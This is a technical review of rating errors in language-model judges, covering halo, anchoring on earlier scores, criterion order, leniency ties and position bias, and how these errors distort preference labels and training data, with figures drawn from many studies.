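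Another test in the same paper comes closer to measuring halo. On the same pair, the model was asked which business model was the better idea and, separately, which was more likely to succeed, and its answers differed by only 0.3 percentage points. When it was asked which was better written, its answers shifted by more than 12 points. The model therefore distinguished the writing from the business, at least for this pair. The near-identical answers to the first two questions are not evidence of an error, because a better idea may really be more likely to succeed.

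### When the overall score predicts the criteria

If a judge bases its criterion scores on a general impression, its overall score should predict the human ratings on each criterion about as well as its criterion scores do. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) compared overall and criterion scores on 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The human reference scores came from 12 raters, chosen for consistency from a group of 80, and a Rasch model removed differences in their severity. Three judges scored each of ten criteria in a separate prompt and gave an overall score in another. The table shows rank correlations with the human reference for two of the criteria.

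| Rater | Complexity, from the complexity score | Complexity, from the overall score | Willingness to communicate, from its own score | Willingness to communicate, from the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .85 | .93 | .34 | .91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .75 | .74 | .46 | .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .81 | .76 | .55 | .72 |
| One human rater | .74 | .76 | .70 | .75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human complexity ratings better than its complexity score did. The other two judges' complexity scores predicted those ratings slightly better than their overall scores did, but their overall scores predicted the human willingness ratings better than their willingness scores did.

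This happened largely because the human ratings hardly separated the criteria. The human overall score correlated at .98 to .99 with each of the three criteria for which the paper reports this correlation, so any good measure of overall quality would predict all of them. The instructions may have encouraged halo by having the human raters give the overall score before they scored the criteria.

GPT-4.1's score for willingness to communicate is evidence against halo. If the judge had relied on its general impression, the score's correlation with the human ratings would have been close to .91. The correlation was only .34, so the judge was responding to something else, perhaps a different understanding of "willingness". A judge that separates the criteria more than people do can still agree with them less.

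Bannò and colleagues proposed a test that controls for overall quality. They put all ten criteria on a common scale and compared each score with the same essay's average. Suppose an essay is one standard deviation above the mean on nine criteria and exactly at the mean on grammatical accuracy. Its average is 0.9, so its grammatical accuracy score is 0.9 below that average and counts as a relative weakness if that gap is unusually large. A judge that gave every criterion the same score could never find such a weakness. The test is similar to Cronbach's differential accuracy because it measures which essay is strong on which criterion after removing general differences.

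The score combined how many of a judge's findings were right with how many of the true cases it found, and weighted the first more heavily. Random guessing would score about 12.

| Rater | Relative weaknesses | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All three judges picked up some real differences between criteria, about as many as one human rater did. Two human raters together did better on average than any of the models. The human figures are slightly inflated because the reference included each rater's own scores. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Bannò and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result for each criterion. Even so, the judges' separate scores clearly contained some information specific to individual criteria, despite the high correlations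 between criteria.

### The audit's two comparisons

*LLM Judges as Raters* tried to remove true halo statistically. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict every score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. He subtracted each prediction from the actual score and correlated the differences across criteria. If a judge usually scores the same essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the differences for those criteria correlate, which is called residual halo.

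On the Portuguese ENEM essays, residual halo ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite, and averaged .264 across the 12 judges. Trained human raters averaged .148 on the two sets of English essays planned as the comparison. The gap of .116 just exceeded the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance, so the judges appeared to show more halo than the human raters.

But the comparison involved different essays, criteria and languages. The human average also combined two different results, .00 to .07 on one set of essays and .26 on the other. Sunkavalli therefore used 7,700 more calls to have the judges score those two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, then analysed both groups' scores together.

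| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

In the second comparison, the human raters generally showed more halo than the judges. No judge exceeded the human rater with the higher figure on either set. Sunkavalli treats this comparison as replacing the first but considers the question unresolved. He ran it only after seeing the first result, and acknowledges that he might not have run it if the first had found no excess halo.

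There is also reason to doubt the reversed result. The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from at most .26 to at least .36. In the second analysis, the 11 judges probably influenced the estimate of each essay's quality much more than the two people did. If both people thought an essay was better than the judges did, their scores would be above the prediction on every trait, and the method would count this as halo even if they had rated each trait separately and correctly. Combining the scores of a few judges and many people could have the opposite effect.

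Residual halo depends on whose ratings define the quality of the essays. The objection behind the moratorium therefore applies here too, although the method is more sophisticated than a simple correlation. Researchers could avoid the problem by altering one trait in an essay and having both judges and trained raters score it, because they would know which scores should stay the same.

### One call per criterion

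Developers can try to reduce halo in judges without knowing whether judges have more of it than people. In a later, exploratory part of the audit, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 ENEM essays with a separate call for each of the five competencies. Their median residual halo was .16, compared with .31 when they gave all five scores in one call, and residual halo fell for five of the six judges.

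Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents one score from influencing the next within the same output, but the judge can still form the same general impression each time it reads the essay. Hu and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, and a factual contradiction still lowered the scores for grammar.

The lower correlation may also overstate the improvement. A judge's reading of an essay varies a little from call to call. In a single call, a generous reading can raise all five scores together, but in five calls each score varies separately. This moves variance from the general impression (v) to random error (e) in the formula at the start of this section, which lowers the correlation even if the judge separates the criteria no better. Averaging several calls for each criterion would reduce this random error, so a correlation that stayed low after averaging would be more convincing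 evidence of improvement. Sunkavalli reported the change in halo but not whether the score for each competency became more accurate.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on a wider range of material, including essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the texts one criterion at a time in one run and with the whole rubric at once in another. The main conclusions were the same for both methods. On six of the seven sets of material with graded scales, all three models and Jev, the decision model, gave lower scores on average than the human raters. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer in 96.0% of cases with separate calls and 96.8% with the whole rubric.

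Separate calls did not remove the errors the judges shared. However, these comparisons measured accuracy, agreement and cost, so a judge could separate the criteria better without changing any of the main conclusions. Scoring one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, although changes in request routing affected DeepSeek's figure. The extra cost is modest for developers who need a separate score for each criterion.

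People who use a model as a rater can test on their own material whether scoring each criterion in a separate call gives better scores for the money. They can damage one quality in a sample of responses, then score the originals and the altered versions several times, both with separate calls and with a single call for all criteria. If separate calls help, the score for the damaged quality should fall as far as it does with a single call, while the other scores move less.

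## Anchoring: how earlier scores and examples shift a rating

When a judge model scores several criteria in a single call, each score becomes part of the context for the next and can act as an anchor. Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps earlier scores out of that context. The prompt may also contain anchors, such as an earlier reviewer's score for the same response or a reference answer with a score attached.

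| Anchor | Example | What a careful judge could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own score on another criterion | It has just written "Truthfulness: 2" and now has to score clarity | Nothing new, since it has already read the response |
| Someone else's score for the same response | The prompt mentions that an earlier review gave it 2.4 | Something about the response, if the earlier reviewer was competent |
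| The score on a reference answer | The prompt includes a different answer marked 5 | Something about the standard, but nothing about the response |

### Scores written in sequence

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and predicts each piece from the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability that it gives the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ on three criteria is therefore

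p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = p(s₁ | prompt) · p(s₂ | prompt, s₁) · p(s₃ | prompt, s₁, s₂),

where the vertical bar means "given". In this invented example, a judge scores the clarity of one response after writing different scores for its truthfulness.

| Truthfulness score already written | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 | Clarity 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.9 |
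| 5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 3.8 |

The response is the same in every row, so the differences between the averages come only from the number already on the page.

Stureborg and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this effect in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 score each SummEval news summary out of 10 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Summaries that scored above 5 on one criterion tended to score much higher on another than summaries that scored 5 or below. True halo could explain part of this.

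In a second experiment, they moved coherence to each of the four positions and compared GPT-4's coherence scores with those of experts.

| Position of coherence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts | .400 | .391 | .359 | .368 |

True halo can't explain this decline, because the summaries and the criterion stayed the same. But the decline is small, and the lower correlation shows that the later scores agreed less with the experts, not that they moved towards the earlier scores. A more direct test would insert different truthfulness scores into a judge's output and let the judge continue from there.

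The order of criteria also affects newer models. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the criteria for six open models that scored summaries and short stories without giving explanations. Position significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, each covering one model and one criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and reached 0.80 in one case. The order changed in the instructions as well as in the output, so some of this effect may not come from earlier scores.

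Averaging over several orders improved agreement with human scores in half of the comparisons, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Stronger models may be less sensitive to order. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of only the four least capable of the nine models.

### The order of criteria for human raters

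Hyunwoo Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, tested how the order of criteria affects human raters' scores. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 English essays from 1 to 7 on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They scored every essay once with the criteria in that order, once in reverse and once in random order, with a week's break between rounds. They saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back to change a score.

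| Order of criteria | Separation index | Average correlation between criteria | Variance of an essay's scores across criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.68 | .76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | 4.36 | .79 | 0.56 |
| Random | 6.44 | .74 | 0.59 |

The separation index comes from the Rasch model and estimates how many distinct levels of difficulty the criteria have. If raters score all the criteria alike, the criteria look equally difficult, so Kim treated a higher index as a sign of less halo and concluded that random order reduced halo. The correlations support this conclusion only slightly, and the variances are evidence against it, because an essay's scores differed most across criteria in the standard order, which suggests less halo there.

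The index is also indirect. A rater who always scored organisation one point below content would separate the two criteria clearly without noticing which essays were well organised.

Kim's explanation is that similar criteria influence each other more when they are adjacent. Both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, whereas a random order separates each pair about half the time.

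Reversing the order changed no criterion's average by more than 0.10 points on the seven-point scale. The judges that Xu and colleagues tested shifted more, even though their scale was shorter. But their figures compare the highest and lowest of four or six positions, which widens the gap. A fair comparison would need people and models to score the same texts in the same orders.

### An earlier score for the same response

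Some automated systems have a model revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and the score from the last round can stay in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what such a score does. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts that were meant to be competent but not exceptional, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

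- **No metadata:** The judge saw the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision framing:** The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- **Anchored metadata:** The prompt described the answer as a revision and added an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). This produced 185,271 usable scores.

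The table compares anchored metadata with no metadata. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, so a small shift can produce a large d if a judge's scores are very consistent.

| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share that passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
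| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in average score was larger than chance would explain for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though only barely for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3. The drop averaged about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code review. The greater room for scores near the maximum to fall than to rise can't fully explain this, because scores also fell for 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata.

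The experiment doesn't show that the prior score itself caused the drop. The anchored prompt also contained an attempt number and a differently arranged block of metadata that the prompt with only the revision framing lacked. A better control would keep the same block but replace the prior score with an irrelevant number.

The judges may also have become stricter simply because they learned that an earlier version had failed. In that case, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the rating as much as one of 3.9. If the number itself pulls the rating towards it, 1.0 should lower the rating more.

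Kapetanovic and colleagues tried different prior scores with GPT-4.1 and got mixed results. For a piece of creative writing that they chose because it had shown a strong effect, every prior score they tried cut the probability that the rating began with a 5 from 93% to almost zero. For a summary, each extra point on the prior score raised the rating by 0.27 points, so the ratings after prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 would differ by about 0.8. Anchoring predicts the second pattern, although the paper emphasises the first.

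When GPT-4.1 rated the same summary with a warning to disregard the metadata, the size of the prior score made almost no difference, but the rating still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning may have removed the influence of the prior score but not the stricter treatment of a revised answer. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

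Longer reasoning also did not reliably reduce anchoring when models made estimates and decisions instead of rating text. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models five business scenarios with and without an irrelevant number. On average, the models' answers moved towards the number by 16% of the scale.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found clearer evidence of a pull towards a particular verdict when they replaced scores with labels. GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages followed a company's rules, choosing from three labels. On 219 messages that an older model had labelled correctly, they showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were the earlier verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it chose that wrong label 18.7% of the time, up from 11.4%. If seeing the label had only made GPT-4.1 stricter or more confused, its errors would have been less concentrated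 on that label. The warning worked better here, and accuracy did not fall when it was included.

### Reference answers and the layout of the scale

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports how often five judges changed their scores when the layout of the scale changed or the prompt included a scored reference answer. The original prompt listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows results for two of the judges on 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench, which includes human scores.

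| Change to the prompt | Scores changed, GPT-4o | Scores changed, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| A reference answer marked 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Changing the order of the descriptions did not necessarily make the scores worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores rose from .57 to .58 when the descriptions ran from 5 to 1, and to .59 when they were in random order.

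The order of the score descriptions and the choice of symbols can also favour one score over another, though they are not anchors in the strict sense because they don't show the judge an earlier verdict. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B chose the first description too often and Gemma 3 27B the last. When they averaged scores over ten orders instead of using the usual one, the top-rated of four responses changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, since averages can take more values than whole-number scores.

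The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4. With one of these in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the response a similar score. A reference answer marked 5 did not have this effect. It changed more than a third of every judge's scores, but it brought the judges' rankings closer to the human rankings than the lower-scored reference answers did.

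Part of that improvement may come from the reference answer's content, which can show the judge what a correct response contains. Each score also came with a different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Marking the same reference answer 2 in one prompt and 4 in another would isolate it.

### When an anchor is useful evidence

A random prior score should have no influence, but a real one usually contains some information. Suppose the judge's own score and another rater's score have independent random errors with variances v(own) and v(other). The most accurate weighted average gives the other rater's score a weight of

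w = v(own) / (v(own) + v(other)).

If both scores are equally accurate, w is 0.5 and averaging halves the error variance. If the other score is mostly noise, w is close to zero. A judge should therefore rely more on an earlier score when its own score is less certain, but only if its confidence reflects its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confident but wrong could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

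In the test with marketing messages, the older model had labelled 49.7% of the 441 messages correctly. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 labelled 48.8% correctly (167 of the 219 messages that the older model had got right and 48 of the 222 that it had got wrong). The earlier labels were about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own, so giving them some weight would have been reasonable. But the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm an earlier label can do and not the benefit of a correct one.

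Even an informative anchor causes problems if a pipeline treats the two scores as independent. Suppose the first judge gives a response a 2 and the second, without seeing that score, would give it a 4, for an average of 3. If the second judge sees the 2 and gives a 3 instead, the average falls to 2.5 because the first score has counted twice. Pipelines that average judges or use one to check another should therefore hide the earlier score. An earlier score from the same model is even less useful, since Sunkavalli found that judges mostly repeat their own bias.

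A judge's score on one criterion is not evidence about the response when it scores another, but a flaw it found while choosing the first score may be relevant to both.

A scored reference answer can give the judge information it lacks about the standard the developers want it to apply. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds a scored example to the prompt for this purpose. The example helps if it brings the judge's scores closer to those of trusted raters, but does harm if it only makes the judge's scores cluster around the example's score.

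## What rating errors do to preference labels

A preference label records which of two responses was rated higher, so a rating error damages it only if it ties responses that differ in quality or ranks the worse one higher. Leniency and central tendency errors mainly cause ties, while halo errors can reverse the label.

### Ties from leniency and compression

Suppose three judges score two pairs of responses in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The true qualities are 4.6 and 4.2 in the high pair and 2.6 and 2.2 in the low pair. The accurate judge rounds each quality to the nearest whole number. The lenient judge adds one point and the compressing judge halves each quality's distance from 3, both before rounding.

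| Judge | High pair (4.6 and 4.2) | Low pair (2.6 and 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Lenient | 5 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
| Compressing | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

The lenient judge would give the high pair 5.6 and 5.2, but the scale stops at 5, so both responses get a 5. It still ranks the low pair correctly. Leniency therefore produces ties instead of preference labels among the best responses, and more pairs fall into that range as models improve. The compressing judge would give the high pair 3.8 and 3.6 and the low pair 2.8 and 2.6, so both pairs are tied after rounding.

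Even an accurate judge loses some preference labels to rounding, since responses that deserve 4.4 and 4.0 both get a 4. If qualities are spread evenly, the chance that two responses less than a point apart get different scores equals the gap between them, except near the ends of the scale. With a gap of 0.4, the accurate judge gives different scores to 40% of pairs, while the compressing judge, which shrinks the gap to 0.2, does so for 20%.

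Breaking ties at random mislabels half of the tied pairs, and dropping them leaves mostly pairs with an obvious winner. Some pipelines also require a minimum gap between the two scores. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the LLM-jp-4 developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For their helpfulness data, they kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. A lenient judge that added a point to every score would leave the gaps unchanged but let in prompts whose best response deserved only a 6. A judge that halved every gap would exclude pairs that were really 3 points apart.

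Filtering pairs by judge agreement and score gap can discard most of the data. For *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), three judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions about EU financial regulation. A pair became training data only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one judge scored the two answers 1.5 or more points apart. The judges agreed on 858 questions, and 359 pairs met both conditions. If judges compressed their scores, more pairs would fail the gap rule, even when the judges agreed on the better answer for good reasons.

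### Halo can reverse a preference

In this example, accuracy carries 75% of the weight and style 25%. Response A is accurate but clumsy, and response B reads well but contains errors. The judge with halo error moves each accuracy score halfway towards the style score.

| | Accuracy | Style | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true scores | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B, true scores | 2 | 5 | 2.75 |
| A, with halo | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
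| B, with halo | 3.5 | 5 | 3.875 |

A should win by 0.75 points, but B wins by 1.125. A much weaker halo would be enough. If style pulls the accuracy score a fraction h of the way, the weighted scores are

A: 3.5 − 1.5h

B: 2.75 + 2.25h.

The two responses tie at h = 0.2, so B wins whenever halo moves the accuracy rating more than a fifth of the way toward the style rating. Halo of this kind has the same effect as changing the weights the developers chose. At h = 0.5, accuracy counts for 37.5% of the result and style for 62.5%.

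Halo does not always change the overall label. If the judge's general impression equals the correct weighted average, pulling every criterion's score towards that impression leaves the average unchanged. Unlike ties, which developers can count in their data, a label reversed by halo is hard to find because it looks like any other label.

### Inflated scores on the Tülu preference mixture

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often rating two responses separately fails to produce a winner. They drew 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, a public dataset that pairs a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt. Twelve open judge models scored every response ten times without seeing the other one in the pair. On a ten-point scale, the chosen responses often scored above 8, and two judges, Qwen2.5 70B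 and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8.

High scores for rejected responses don't prove leniency, but they leave little room for the chosen responses to score higher. The table compares four judges with GPT-4's preferences. The last two columns are derived from the study's agreement rates with and without ties counted as agreement.

| Judge and scale | Same winner as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite winner |
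|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B, 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Selene 70B, 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the five-point scale, InternLM2.5 agreed with GPT-4 on 85.9% of pairs if ties count as agreement and on 16.9% if they don't. A published agreement rate therefore means little unless readers know how ties were counted.

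The ten-point scale reduced ties for all four judges, but the new decisions were more accurate for some judges than for others. Llama 3's ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, of which 11.1 became agreements and 4.3 became disagreements. InternLM2.5's ties fell by 35.2 points, split almost evenly between agreements and disagreements. Some of Llama 3's ties had hidden real preferences, while InternLM2.5 seems to have been unable to tell the responses apart.

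Scores also varied between runs. Even the most consistent judges gave a response its most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in only 40% to 50%. A one-point win in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Girrbach and colleagues tried to recover hidden preferences with probability-weighted scores, the expected values that ActiveUltraFeedback also uses. These scores help only if the probabilities behind them reflect quality. Compared with ten-point scores with ties broken at random, they raised average accuracy over ten sets of pairs from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B.

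### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, depends on the same comparisons as a preference label. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference scores at .47 across all responses, but at only .27 among responses to the same prompt.

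Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, as some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. A judge can reach a respectable correlation with these scores by recognising which prompts get good answers, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and tied 67% of the pairs, while the reference scores tied 16%. Landesberg measured the result as recovery:

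recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice),

where each term is the average quality of the selected response. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a judge with 21% recovery about 0.78.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare responses directly. On 3,662 pairs where it had scored both responses equally but one had a higher reference score, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. Direct comparison often identified the better response when separate scoring did not. No formula applied to the separate scores afterwards could have recovered the difference, because it would turn equal scores into equal results.

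In a trial with 500 prompts, scoring each response five times and averaging the scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new winners were probably no better than random picks.

Judges were worse at finding the best of four responses when they compared all six pairs than when they scored each response separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with pairwise comparison for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts), and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). GPT-5's 79.8% shouldn't be compared with its 21% in the main experiment because the two are so far apart. Still, a judge that does well on individual pairs may not rank several responses better.

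### What pairwise comparison removes and adds

Pairwise comparison uses no scale, so it removes any offset that the two responses share and much of the effect of compression. The lenient judge in the example above would pick the right winner in both pairs. Differences in severity between judges can't affect the label either, because the same judge sees both responses.

Halo error remains when a judge compares two responses directly. A judge that lets style influence its view of accuracy will favor the response whose style it likes whether it scores the two separately or together, and seeing them side by side may make the style more noticeable. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open judges, two small Llama and Qwen models and two larger ones. They recorded which response in a pair each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing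 response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and ran the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of cases when the judge scored the responses separately. Some rewrites may have improved the response, so some flips may not have been errors, but both methods judged the same rewrites.

In another test, the judges had to consider only how well two responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses followed all the instructions equally well, so the right answer was a tie. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. In pairwise comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

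This seems to contradict Landesberg's result, in which direct comparison solved the problem of ties. Both results make sense if a judge exaggerates any difference it detects between two responses shown together. The exaggeration helps when the responses differ in quality but does harm when they differ only in tone.

Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separated it from real preference by running comparisons in both orders. Verdicts ran from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the response shown first. If q is the judge's preference for a response over its rival and b is its preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when that response comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Therefore

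q = (verdict when first − verdict when second) / 2

b = (verdict when first + verdict when second) / 2.

A judge that gives +1 in both orders has q = 0 and b = 1. It has no preference between the two responses and favours whichever comes first. The average b was +0.89 for a Nemotron model and −0.33 for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, which leaned towards the second position. When Nemotron compared a response with an identical copy, it called a tie only 42.3% of the time.

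Running both orders cancels b, but it leaves halo in q because a response keeps its style wherever it appears. Repeating a comparison in the same order removes neither bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found severe position bias in two that companies use in products, although both had a test-retest reliability above .95. Bias towards longer responses was very small in all 21, so the wordiness effect that Tripathi and colleagues found may not apply to newer judges.

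Gondara and colleagues also compared five scoring formats on 15,406 responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the "fixed rival" format, the judge compared every response to a prompt with one of the others. In the tournament, it compared every pair once. The table shows DeepSeek's results. The last column is the share of prompts for which the selected response had the highest original GPT-4 score.

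| Format | Tie for first place | Matched GPT-4's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 78% | 50.5% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 60% | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 45% | 60.7% |
| Comparison with a fixed rival | 23% | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 5% | 54.4% |
| Random choice | | 35.7% |

The tournament had the fewest ties but agreed with GPT-4 less often than either numerical scale. Position bias partly explains this, because the tournament always showed the earlier-listed response first. DeepSeek picked the last of four listed responses for 44.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected without a position effect. A tournament that showed each pair in both orders might do better. The comparison with GPT-4 may also favour the numerical scales, because GPT-4's scores came from separate ratings on numerical scales rather than comparisons between pairs.

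All three judges mostly gave multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, and DeepSeek did so 99.6% of the time. The researchers calculated that the scale distinguished responses only about as well as one with 7 to 12 equally used scores would.

### Noise in the UltraFeedback labels

UltraFeedback contains many preference labels that its own ratings don't support. *MAPES* (2026) started with 43,080 pairs that had complete ratings and an overall preference for the chosen response. In 5,417 of them (12.6%), the chosen response did not score higher than the rejected one on any of the four criteria. Its average rating couldn't have been higher either, so the overall preference must have come from something else. GPT-4's separate overall score is the likely source, since Argilla had found that this score often didn't match response quality.

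Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked UltraFeedback's labels with a separate reward model, which preferred the chosen response in only about 75% of pairs. Reward models also err, so not all of the other 25% are labeling mistakes. This model's training data included UltraFeedback, which should, if anything, have made it agree with the labels more often.

Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the disputed labels did harm by removing them and training two models with direct preference optimization. The table shows average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills.

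| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| All UltraFeedback pairs | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| Disputed pairs removed | 52.85 | 59.04 |

Removing the disputed pairs more than doubled the benefit of preference training for Llama, from 1.30 to 2.76 points, and increased it by about a third for Qwen. The same filter also improved average results on the study's other four datasets. These gains are evidence that wrong labels do harm, but not that halo or leniency caused the wrong labels, because random scoring errors and arbitrary choices between tied responses would also create disputed labels.

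Keeping only clear wins worked less well. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, training on the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps between the reward model's scores lowered the average result by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose scores were in the right order, however small the gap, raised it by 0.72 and 0.37. The stricter rule also left much less data, which may explain part of the loss. The result is still a reason for caution about discarding close pairs, since many may have correct and useful labels.

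### Whether ties harm training

Ties directly hinder some forms of reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen models this way on medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each response against a list of criteria, using either true or false or a rating from 0 to 10. The ratings reduced ties in all eight training set-ups. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they also led to better results in seven of eight comparisons, by about 0.01 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. With a weaker judge, they led to better results in only three of eight.

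GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Models trained on the ratings still scored higher, possibly because the ratings distinguished between more responses. Part of the advantage could also come from the evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, which is a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B.

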